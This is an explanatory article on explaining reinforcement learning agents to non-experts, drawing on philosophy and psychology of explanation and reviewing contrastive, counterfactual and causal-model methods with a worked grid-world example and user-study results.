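# Explaining reinforcement learning agents to non-experts with the philosophy and psychology of explanation

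## What a reinforcement learning agent is, and what is known about how people explain

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, rather than from examples of correct actions, how to get the most reward over time. Each action changes the agent's surroundings, and the agent occasionally receives a number that serves as a reward or penalty. It gradually comes to favour the actions that led up to rewards. Such agents play Go and Atari games and control robots, some of them very well, but their training does not produce reasons for their actions that a non-expert could follow. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons, and since about 2017 part of the field has built on what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other.

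### A grid world with five squares

A grid world is a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. One example has four squares in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, and a fifth square directly below square 2. The agent starts on square 2 and can pick up a key by stepping onto square 1. Square 4 is the exit, behind a locked door, and reaching it brings a reward of 10. The fifth square holds a coin worth 4. Taking the coin or reaching the exit ends the game, and every other move brings a reward of 0.

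A state is the information the agent has about its situation at one moment, which here is the square it stands on and whether it holds the key. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. The agent's policy is its rule for which action to take in each state. To compare a small reward now with a larger one later, RL multiplies a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin is worth its full 4 because the agent can reach it in one move. The exit takes four moves (left for the key, then right three times), so its reward arrives three steps later than the coin's would and counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.29.

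That figure is a Q-value: the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent expects from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. These are the Q-values on square 2:

| State | Left | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 7.29 | 5.90 | 4 |
| Key in hand | 7.29 | 9 | 4 |

If the agent goes right without the key, it meets the locked door, turns back, fetches the key and reaches the exit on the sixth move, which gives 5.90. The best policy chooses the action with the highest number in each row, so the agent goes left without the key and right with it. If the designer sets the discount factor to 0.5 instead, the trip for the key is worth only 1.25 and the agent takes the coin.

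An agent can arrive at such numbers by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that starts with arbitrary values, say all zeros, and corrects one of them after each move. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward that followed, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The term with "max" is the largest Q-value on offer in the next state, and α, the learning rate, sets how large a correction the agent makes. Take α = 0.5. The first time the agent walks through the door, the value of that last move rises from 0 to 5. On the next run along the same route, the move before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Credit creeps back one move per run, and the step that fetches the key gets a value above zero only on the fourth. In a grid this small the Q-values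 fit in a table. For large problems, such as games played from screen images, a neural network approximates them, and then there is no table to look at either.

### Why the numbers do not explain the move

Even the people who build such systems may not understand why they act as they do. In the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the master Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, write that David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations. Someone without expertise in machine learning cannot go through the calculations in this way.

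RL agents are hard to explain partly because their actions can have delayed effects. A classifier that learns from labelled examples handles each input separately, so an explanation of its output can point to the parts of the input that mattered. An RL agent, as Dazeley and colleagues stress, is in its present state only because of its earlier actions, and its reward may come many actions later. In the grid world, the step left earns nothing and leads away from the exit, and it matters only because it makes a later move possible. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain: one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, installing a light switch lets someone press it, which turns on the light. Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI*, gives an example from the strategy game StarCraft II, where an agent trains marines because having enough of them enables an attack. Explaining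 this only as "to have more units" leaves out the attack.

The other part is that many agents are model-free, meaning they learn which actions lead to more reward without storing any description of how their world works. The table above contains 7.29 and 5.90 but no mention of a key or a door. "Left, because 7.29 is more than 5.90" is an exact account of the choice, but it doesn't help a puzzled onlooker understand it. To explain the choice in terms of the key, someone has to add a description of what the actions do, which the agent never had. A model-based agent works out its policy from such a description, which consists of the transition function (which next states may follow each action, and how probable each one is) and the reward function.

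But the dependence of each state on earlier actions also helps with explanation, because it links an agent's moves into a record that a classifier's separate decisions don't provide. Dazeley and colleagues point out that every recorded move, with the states before and after it, implies something about cause and effect, and that a long enough record could support explanations of why an action served a distant goal.

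Researchers have proposed many methods for filling the gap. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, chosen up to 2024, and sorts the methods by how they work and by what they explain, which can be the whole policy (a global explanation), one sequence of moves, or one action in one state (a local explanation). Among the global methods, the survey counts 54 works that learn a policy people can read directly, such as a set of rules, and 34 that train a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the agent. The survey has no separate category for methods that start from findings about people. For example, it places summaries of an agent's behaviour under the policy, and explanations that split the reward into parts under the single action. Most test environments are simple. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactual methods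 for RL, which present a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, have so far run only in simplified environments like grid worlds and Atari games.

### What people do when they explain

Many methods in the wider field of explainable AI began from their designers' own sense of what a good explanation looks like. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, compared this to what the software designer Alan Cooper called the inmates running the asylum, where software is bad because programmers design it for themselves. They argued that the people who understand a decision-making model best are poorly placed to say what will help someone who does not understand it.

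Miller and colleagues checked how far the complaint held by reviewing the 23 articles on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They left out one, a survey of the psychology of explanation, and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Eleven of those cited no experimental research on human explanation, four cited some, and one derived its algorithm from it; they could not settle the remaining case. Of the 14 papers with a method to evaluate, four used data from human behaviour. Miller and colleagues call the scan illustrative, and it does not support a stronger claim. A low score also did not always mean that researchers had neglected people, since one team working on classifiers scored zero for its use of the literature because it had run its own experiments to learn what its users needed. Few researchers can do that for every method, which is the practical argument for borrowing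 from existing research on human explanation.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He focused mainly on everyday explanations, which answer why a particular thing happened, and drew four main findings.

Explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they don't mention the alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose a viewer asks why the grid-world agent went left. The right answer depends on her foil. If she expected the agent to head for the exit, the answer is that the door is locked and the key is on the left. If she expected it to take the coin, the answer is that the exit is worth more, even after the delay.

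People also select among causes, usually naming only one or two when they explain an event. They rarely want every cause and could not take them all in. The psychologist Denis Hilton charted the causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People will accept "because of faulty seals" as an explanation of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but would find "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere" absurd, although the oxygen was also a cause. Oxygen is present at every launch, but most launches don't have faulty seals, and people tend to choose abnormal causes. This is one of several biases that affect which causes they select.

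Causes make better explanations than statistical relationships do, although Miller does not claim that truth and likelihood are unimportant. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. Telling her that most students scored around 50% would be true but would not satisfy her. Explaining why most students got that score would be better, and explaining why she got it would be better still. A Q-value is an expected sum of rewards, so this finding gives some reason to doubt that showing people Q-values will be enough of an explanation.

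Finally, explanations are social. The explainer passes knowledge to a listener and fits the explanation to what the listener seems to know already. In one experiment, Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. They told some participants that the partner already knew about George, others that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight, and others that the partner knew neither. Participants picked causes they thought the partner didn't know about. Miller adds that all of this also applies to explanations without words, such as diagrams, which can be relevant or irrelevant to the question.

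### Generating, selecting and evaluating

Miller's survey separates three mental steps in explanation. The first is generating, which he calls causal connection, the search for the causes of an event. People sometimes infer causes from clues, and sometimes imagine the event without a possible cause. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues observed people doing the second. They showed participants two colliding balls, asked where one would have gone without the collision, and tracked the participants' eyes, which followed the path the ball would have taken. The second step is selecting the few causes worth mentioning. The third is evaluating, in which the explainee, the person who receives the explanation, decides whether it is good enough.

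When people evaluate explanations, likelihood counts for less than one might think. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and suffered from fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had caught a stomach virus. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out that, without figures, people may have assumed that each condition was equally common, in which case a single cause really is more probable than three at once. She repeated the test with information on how common each disease was. The preference for the simple explanation shrank but survived, and the explanation with several causes had to be a good deal more probable before people chose it. The preference shrank again when she stated the joint probability outright, so some of it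 came from difficulty with the arithmetic.

In his 2020 talk, Miller gave probabilities for the pregnancy case: 80% for no exercise, 50% each for mononucleosis and the virus, and 15% for pregnancy. If the three separate causes are independent, the probability that all three are present is 20%, so a doctor who considered only probability would choose them over pregnancy, but most people would not.

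Separating the steps is useful in practice because a computer method may carry out one and not the others. A program that lists everything that contributed to a decision has generated causes, which Miller calls causal attribution, but a lay person still has to find the explanation in the list. Miller also suggests that generating causes is easier for an agent explaining its own decision than for a person, because the causes are certain and don't have to be inferred. This is fair for a program that plans with explicit goals, but for a model-free agent it is true only of the last comparison, 7.29 against 5.90. The first number is larger because of a fact about keys and doors, which an explanation method has to reconstruct from outside the agent.

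### The case for borrowing, and what it assumes

The simplest argument for modelling machine explanations on human ones is that the people receiving them are human. Whatever kind of thing produced the behaviour, a person will ask about it with an alternative, or foil, in mind, lose patience with a long list of causes, and judge the answer by its relevance and simplicity. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, whom Miller cites, make the stronger claim that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations that use the same concepts they use for human behaviour, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

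Evidence for the first half of that claim dates to 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. More recent evidence for the second half comes from *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), in which participants rated explanations that cited a purpose as better than counterfactual ones, regardless of whether the car had a human driver or drove itself. This is good support for what de Graaf and Malle say people expect, but the ratings don't show whether the explanations helped participants understand the car any better.

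The case for borrowing from research on how people explain also assumes that an explanation in the form people prefer can be true of a learned agent, and that it will give them a more accurate mental model, the internal picture they use to predict what the agent will do. People predict one another well in terms of beliefs and desires, even if, as Miller grants, such concepts may not truly cause behaviour. Most of his examples of machines that could use these terms are planners and similar programs, which hold explicit goals that an explanation can quote. A model-free agent instead has a policy fitted to a reward signal that its designer chose. Researchers have to check, for each method, whether talk of goals, reasons and causes describes that policy or only seems to. Miller remarks that a less likely but more convincing explanation might serve better when the aim is to win a person's trust,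 so the listener's approval should not settle the question.

Experiments with people mostly use two kinds of measure. A satisfaction rating records how far participants agree with statements about the explanation, such as that it satisfied them or contained enough information, as in the *CausalXRL* (2026) questionnaire. Task prediction tests whether a person who has seen explanations of an agent can predict what it will do next in a given state. *ReShap* (2026) used a version of this test with Atari games, giving participants a readable form of the policy and asking them to work out the agent's action in selected game states. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings alone show people's opinions of an explanation and cannot establish that it works.

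## Answering why the agent did one thing rather than another

The right answer to a why-question depends on the foil, so a program that explains an agent needs a rule for choosing which causes to mention for a given foil. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed one, the difference condition, in *Making a Difference*. Under this condition, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Several methods for RL agents use some version of this rule, and experiments on people have given them mixed support.

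### The difference condition

When there is a famine in India, a farmer may blame the drought, while someone from the World Health Organization may blame the government for not keeping enough food in reserve. Both name real causes, but they are using different foils. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine is in India rather than in other countries.

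Lipton modelled his condition on John Stuart Mill's method for finding causes, which compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If both had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but no longer explains the contrast. David Lewis, another philosopher, had proposed that the explanation should be something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil. His example was his own visit to Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford, which he explained by Monash's invitation. But if Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford.

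Contrast can also help people diagnose faults. When a car is belching black smoke, explaining why it is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to point to the fault than listing every cause, because many of those causes are also needed for the engine to run.

The agent in the five-square grid world passes square 2 twice, going left the first time and right the second. A viewer might ask why it did not do the same thing both times. The square, the layout and the policy are the same on both visits, and only the key differs, so the key explains the contrast. This works because both moves happened. If the viewer instead asks why the agent didn't go right on its first visit, she is asking about a move that never happened. Lipton admits that his condition has trouble with such questions. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but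 there is no second thermometer in which it fell. He suggests adding a claim about how things would have been different, but doesn't work the idea out. Many questions about an agent's single moves also lack a second case for comparison, so the program has to construct one.

### Foils and counterfactuals

Miller warns that writers use "counterfactual" for both alternative outcomes and alternative causes. A foil is an alternative outcome, such as the agent going right. The counterfactuals people use to judge causes involve an alternative cause, such as the agent already holding the key. The sentence "if it had held the key, it would have gone right" includes both. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) uses "counterfactual explanation" to mean an account of the past events that would have brought about the foil.

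An RL agent's action results from its state and policy, and it also causes what follows. A designer can therefore replace the action with the foil (the alternative the user asked about) and work out what would have followed, or keep the policy and change the state until the agent chooses the foil. These approaches give different explanations, and one may easily answer a question that the other can't.

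### Turning the question into a second policy

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, swapped the action. In their example, an agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

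The program first turns the foil into a set of bonuses, Q_I, for the actions the user named: "right" earns a bonus until there is a wall to the right, and then "up" does. It adds these to the agent's own Q-values, Q_t:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The foil policy chooses actions from Q_f in the same way that the agent normally chooses them from its own values. The bonuses add to those values but do not force the agent's moves, so the foil policy can depart from the user's route where another action leads to more reward in the long run. Each bonus is weighted by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the state the user asked about and σ is a setting. This weight falls to 37% at a distance of σ and to almost nothing at 3σ, beyond which the foil policy behaves like the original one.

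Next, the program simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps. The simulation requires a model of how actions change the state, which must be learned separately if the agent has none. Classifiers then translate the simulated states and actions into concepts the developer has chosen, such as being next to a trap or reaching the goal. Finally, the program takes the agent's list of expected consequences, removes any that are also on the foil's list, and puts the rest into a template sentence.

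In the five-square grid world, suppose the viewer asks why the agent goes left rather than down to the coin. Left is worth 7.29 and down is worth 4, so any bonus above 3.29 makes down better. A bonus of 3.5 gives Q_f(down) = 7.5. Simulating the agent's own policy produces the key, the open door and the exit, while simulating the foil policy produces the coin. The explanation would be something like "going left gets me the key and takes me to the exit". If the program subtracts in both directions, which van der Waa and colleagues also allow, the explanation can add that going down would have got the coin.

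If the viewer asks why the agent did not go right, the method runs into trouble. The paper's rule for the size of a bonus uses the immediate rewards of the two actions. Leaving aside the distance weight and any change of discount factor, which make no difference on the starting square, the rule is

R_I = (R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)) × (1 + ε)

where a_f is the foil action, a_t is the agent's own action and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.1, going down for the coin gets a bonus of (4 − 0) × 1.1 = 4.4, which is enough. But neither left nor right brings any immediate reward, so going right gets a bonus of zero and the "foil" policy goes left. To do what the paper intends, the bonus would have to exceed the gap between the Q-values, here 1.39.

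Even with that repaired, the subtraction can remove the answer. Suppose the foil is one step to the right, after which the agent follows its learned policy. It still fetches the key and reaches the exit, but two moves later. Everything on the agent's own list is also on the foil's list, so nothing remains. The locked door is on the foil's list alone, so it appears only if the program subtracts in both directions, and the delay does not appear at all. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates Lipton's condition into description logics (formal languages for representing knowledge) and describes a related problem. The direct translation is a two-way subtraction like this one, and the paper argues that it may not fully explain the difference between fact and foil and proposes further requirements.

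This method explains a choice by a difference in the future rather than the difference in the past that Lipton's condition concerns. The substitution is reasonable because a choice and its foil share the same past up to the moment of choosing, and the agent's training favoured actions for what they led to. With a model-free agent, however, the consequences come from the added simulation and are described in the developer's vocabulary. Action influence models also answer "why not" questions, but they use a causal graph of the game instead.

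Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey in which 82 people saw pairs of explanations about the grid with the monster and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They preferred explanations of the policy to explanations of single actions, and more information to less. The researchers note that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. Some explanations were contrastive, but they always compared the agent's choice with its second-best action or policy, never with an alternative a participant had asked about. The survey measured only which explanations people preferred, not how well they understood the agent.

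### Whether a contrast saves the reader effort

Miller reports Lipton's view that a contrastive explanation is generally easier to derive than a complete one. For example, an insect's six legs are enough to explain why a program labelled it a beetle rather than a spider, so the explanation can leave out its eyes and wings. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether contrastive explanations of a whole policy are also easier to use.

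Their participants predicted the moves of a player, Bob, in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. A complete explanation was a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions about Bob's position and nearby obstacles, in which every branch ended in a move. In a contrastive explanation, some branches ended instead in the instruction to do the same as Alice, another player. Participants first had to memorize Alice's policy, which was to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if the way was blocked. Small trees had four or five endings, and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers chose Bob's policies so that they could pair each size of complete tree with each size of contrastive tree for the same policy.

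The researchers recruited 87 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 each answered four questions with complete explanations and four with contrastive ones. Because participants were told to put accuracy before speed and most answers were correct, the main measure was response time, adjusted for each person's average speed. Participants also rated how hard each prediction was.

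| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster with | Easier with | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |

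Complete explanations did better on speed, ease or both whenever they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and did no worse when they were larger. No difference in accuracy was significant. Participants are unlikely to have found contrastive explanations harder because they forgot Alice's policy, since 98% answered a question about it correctly halfway through the contrastive block. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping her policy in mind while reading the tree took extra effort. They also expect contrastive explanations to compare more favourably if the complete ones become too large to follow, but they did not test this.

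This is good evidence against the idea that a contrastive format by itself makes an explanation easier to use, but much weaker evidence about answering someone's question. The researchers generated Bob's policies from random rules, so his moves had no purpose that could be explained. The trees showed participants what Bob would do and under which conditions, but not what he would gain by it. The foil was Alice's policy, which participants had memorised a few minutes earlier. Normally, a foil is what a person expected to see. Nobody had asked why Bob did anything, whereas someone puzzled by a move already has the foil in mind and doesn't need to learn it.

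The study also excluded the 41% of recruits who failed the practice questions, and they may be closer to the non-experts for whom such explanations are meant. Narayanan and colleagues say that their results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with this kind of task. They also cite a study in which contrast did help. Its participants' task was to compare two agents and choose the better one, and they did this more effectively from a summary of where the agents disagreed than from two separate summaries.

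### Changing the state until the agent acts differently

A designer can get a different kind of answer by keeping the policy fixed and changing the state. In the grid world, putting the key in the agent's hand on square 2 makes it go right, so it went left because it did not have the key. The two rows of Q-values are enough to find this answer without a simulation, although the answer leaves out what the key is for. This approach cannot answer the coin question, which was easy for the other approach, because the agent never goes down from square 2. The coin's value of 4 is less than that of the best alternative, which is 7.29 without the key and 9 with it. Only a change to the rewards would produce the foil, and the rewards are not part of the state.

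When an agent plays a game from screen images, there is no single entry to change, and most random changes to the pixels produce nonsense. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to draw a counterfactual state, an image that differs as little as possible from the current one but in which the agent would act differently. The agent's own network condenses the image into 256 numbers, then turns those numbers into a probability for each action. The method converts the numbers into a form in which small changes still correspond to plausible game situations, and searches for the nearest point at which the alternative action becomes the most probable. Another network, the generator, draws a new image from the altered probabilities and a summary of the original image. Training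 removes anything from this summary that would reveal the agent's action, because otherwise the generator reproduces the original image regardless of the new probabilities.

One of their examples comes from Q*bert, a game in which a character changes the colour of cubes by hopping onto them. The generated image shows that the agent would have hopped up and to the left if it had already visited the cube up and to the right. Other images are less convincing. In one from the submarine game Seaquest, the generator drew two submarines, although its training images never contained more than one. Saulières reproduces a Ms Pac-Man example made with this method. The image is supposed to show when the agent would move Ms Pac-Man left, but she has disappeared from it.

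Olson and colleagues tested the method on 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. Each watched two agents play Space Invaders and tried to identify the faulty one. One agent could not see its own ship, but the two scored about the same and the fault was hard to spot from the videos. Participants then looked at ten explained moments for each agent, noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their notes and answered again. Half of the participants got counterfactual states. The others got the most similar real image from 25 million recorded frames in which the agent had acted differently.

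With counterfactual states, the share of participants who picked the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% also identified the fault, which none of them had done from the videos. Among participants shown recorded images instead, the share fell from 63% to 47%, though that drop was not significant. The nearest recorded image often had many aliens added or missing, and participants found the explanations confusing. The chart alone can't account for the improvement, because both groups saw one, though several participants said it had influenced them heavily. The result still calls for caution because the researchers tuned the image generator differently for the faulty agent to make its changes easier to see. In all the images drawn for that agent, the ship stayed where it was, which was a strong clue.

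Only five of the methods in Saulières' survey use counterfactual states as explanations. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) sorts images by the action the agent would take and learns to translate an image from one group into another, so it doesn't need access to the agent's network. Its user study found that the translated images can help people understand an agent's strategy, but it also found shortcomings.

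A counterfactual state may also be hard for the agent to reach, because two states can look almost identical yet be many moves apart. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) therefore searched for sequences of actions leading from the current state to one where the agent would take the foil action. They preferred sequences that are short, that the agent is likely to follow, and that reliably end in the foil action even when outcomes are partly random. They illustrate the second requirement with an agent that can open a door with either a red or a blue key. If it prefers the blue key, it is misleading to explain that it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red one. They report that participants understood and predicted agents better with these counterfactuals than with those from *GANterfactual-RL*, but were not significantly better at choosing the right agent.

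*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) applies the idea to past actions to explain failures. After a crash, saying that the car would have been safe in the left lane is true but useless if another vehicle was occupying that lane. The program looks for changes to the car's last few actions that would have prevented the crash. Following research on people, it favours few changes, because people prefer selective explanations, and recent ones, because people tend to change what happened last when they imagine a different outcome. But in a test with a highway driving task, the explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures, so building in these preferences does not guarantee useful explanations.

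### "Why not" questions about teams of agents

When several agents work together and each sees only its surroundings, a person may want to know why none of them did a particular task. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, answer questions of the form "why don't these agents do this task under these conditions?" Their program records many runs, including which tasks came before which. It then compares the user's conditions with those under which the agents did complete the task, and computes the shortest logical formula that separates the two. If the user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't do task C when only task A is complete, the answer might be that task B may need to be complete as well. The answer includes "may" because the agents act without a shared clock, and the records do not always show whether B came before C.

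This comes closer to Lipton's condition than the methods for single moves do, because the recorded successes supply real cases for comparison. But they show only what regularly accompanied success. If B always happened to be complete by the time the agents did C, the program could list B as a condition for C even if C did not depend on it.

Boggess and colleagues tested the answers on 21 people, who read explanations about a search-and-rescue team of four agents. For a "why not" question, participants saw a map with a failed task and an explanation, then predicted what would happen on a second map. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations than with a baseline, and they rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust. No existing method handled such teams, so the researchers built the baseline by applying a single-agent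 method to each agent separately and merging the results. The baseline left out the uncertain conditions and could miss dependencies between agents. Since both sets of explanations answered the same "why not" questions, the result supports including those conditions and dependencies, but does not show that a contrastive answer is better than some other kind. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves. In the largest warehouse simulation, with 19 tasks, the program's answer to a question about when agents do a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, far too many for a person to use.

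### Working out which foil the user means

In several of these studies, the researchers or their program picked the foil. Van der Waa and colleagues used the second-best action or policy in their survey, and Olson and colleagues used the action that required the largest change to the agent's internal state. Neither choice depends on the user's question. On square 2, the second-best action is to go right, so a viewer wondering about the coin would get an answer about a locked door.

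The user can state the foil instead, but then someone has to translate it into a form the program can use. Van der Waa and colleagues give the reward bonuses for their example question but no general way to derive them from a sentence. Boggess and colleagues avoid the problem by using fixed question forms, but people can then ask only about tasks and conditions the program already represents.

People often leave the foil unsaid because listeners are good at working it out from wording and tone. Miller gives the example of "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The speaker may have expected her to leave it closed, to open the window, or to let Michael open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have explained that too. Lipton held that a sensible fact and foil have largely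 similar histories, and Miller infers that people could use this similarity to guess the foil. This helps only a little with an agent's single move, because all the moves available from a square share the same history, so a listener can't use similarity to tell whether the foil is going right or going down.

The user's expectation is a more promising guide to the foil. People tend to ask about events that surprise them, so the foil is often what they thought would happen. Narayanan and colleagues mention that a contrast policy could be the one the user would have followed without the agent. A program with a reasonable model of that policy could look up what the user would have done on square 2 and use that as the foil. If she has not noticed that the door is locked, the foil would be going right. If the model is wrong, though, she gets a fluent answer to a question she did not ask. With only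 three possible moves, it is safer to answer both foils in a short sentence each, but this quickly becomes impractical when there are many actions or when the foil is a whole route.

Some why-questions may have no foil. Most of the researchers Miller reviewed think that every why-question contains one, but Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They think people who are merely curious often ask about a plain fact and want an unbroken chain of causes, whereas people who are surprised ask for a contrast. A curious viewer of the grid world would want to hear about the key, the door and the exit in order, and an answer tailored to a guessed foil would leave out some of these steps. Similarly, the participants in the maze experiment had no expectation about Bob for an explanation to correct, and a complete description of what he would do served them at least as well as a contrast.

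## Building a causal account of what actions do

A model-free agent has no description of how its world works, so Madumal, Miller and colleagues added one from outside in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). Citing the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman's book *Causal Models* (2005), they started from the claim that people understand the world through mental models of cause and effect. People use these models to decide what to do, explain new events and imagine how things could have gone otherwise. If Sloman is right, an explanation that fills a gap in someone's causal model should help them more than a list of Q-values.

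### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each one from its direct causes. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with scurvy, the disease that sailors got from a lack of vitamin C. Their model has three yes-or-no variables: whether a sailor eats fruit, whether he gets vitamin C and whether he has scurvy. These are endogenous variables, meaning that the model has an equation for each. Exogenous variables stand for outside influences that the model does not explain. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations might be:

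fruit = U₁

vitamin C = 1 if fruit = 1 or U₂ = 1, otherwise 0

scurvy = 1 if vitamin C = 0 and U₃ = 1, otherwise 0

Here U₁ is whatever determines the sailor's diet, U₂ is some other source of vitamin C, and U₃ is a voyage long enough for him to fall ill. Fruit does not appear in the equation for scurvy because it protects the sailor only through vitamin C. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph fruit → vitamin C → scurvy.

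The effect of an intervention, such as making every sailor eat fruit, can be calculated by replacing the first equation with "fruit = 1" and leaving the others unchanged. Comparing sailors who already eat fruit with those who don't could give a different answer, since the fruit-eaters might be officers with a better diet overall. The equations can also be used to work out what would have happened to one person under different conditions. Suppose a sailor ate no fruit and has scurvy. The equations imply that he had no other source of vitamin C (U₂ = 0) and that his voyage was long (U₃ = 1). Keeping those two values and changing fruit to 1 gives vitamin C = 1 and scurvy = 0, so he would not have developed scurvy if he had eaten fruit.

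Madumal and colleagues use a version of these models by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who define an explanation as the causes that the explainee does not already know. This agrees with the experiment on George's assault charge, in which people picked causes they thought their partner did not know. But Madumal and colleagues assume no knowledge of what the explainee knows, so their method has to shorten explanations another way.

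### Putting actions on the arrows

An action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. Madumal and colleagues' main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II with nine state variables and four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training a marine and attacking. One equation gives the number of units in the agent's army as a function of how many supply depots and barracks it has, and this equation applies only when the agent trains a marine.

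The researchers drew the graph by hand. Arrows run from supply depots and barracks to army units, and from army units to destroyed enemy units and destroyed enemy buildings. The last two are the reward variables because no arrows leave them.

The program learns the equations while the agent trains. It stores every move as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, then fits the equations to these records by regression. A record of building a supply depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. This is easier than learning a complete model of the game, because the arrows determine which variables belong in which equation and a rough approximation may be good enough for an explanation. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the direction of causes by hand fairly easily and can test their assumptions against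 the data.

### The first and last links of the chain

When a user asks why the agent took an action, the program finds the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. Everything along the way makes up the complete explanation. In a large graph this could be far too long, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only:

- the variable that the action changes directly
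- the variables immediately before the rewards
- the reward variables themselves

A minimally complete explanation gives the first and last links of the chain. The first link supplies the immediate reason for the action. The last link is included because Madumal and colleagues read work by the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton as showing that goals matter most when people explain actions. A reward is only a number, so the variables around it have to express the goal. For building a supply depot, the chain runs from depots to army units to destroyed units and buildings. This chain is so short that the minimally complete explanation is the same as the complete one.

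For a "why not" question, the program works out a minimally complete explanation for the agent's action and another for the foil, then keeps only what differs between them, following the difference condition. In the researchers' example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program compares the actual state with one in which building barracks would have been the better choice:

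| Variable | Actual state | State favouring barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed enemy units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed enemy buildings | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs. The program puts this difference into a template, and the user reads that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

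The sentence leaves out both numbers, so the user does not learn that the agent has one depot and would get to three before building barracks. It also omits army units because there are 22 in both columns, even though an army is the reason to have depots. Someone who has never played StarCraft would have to get that connection from the accompanying graph.

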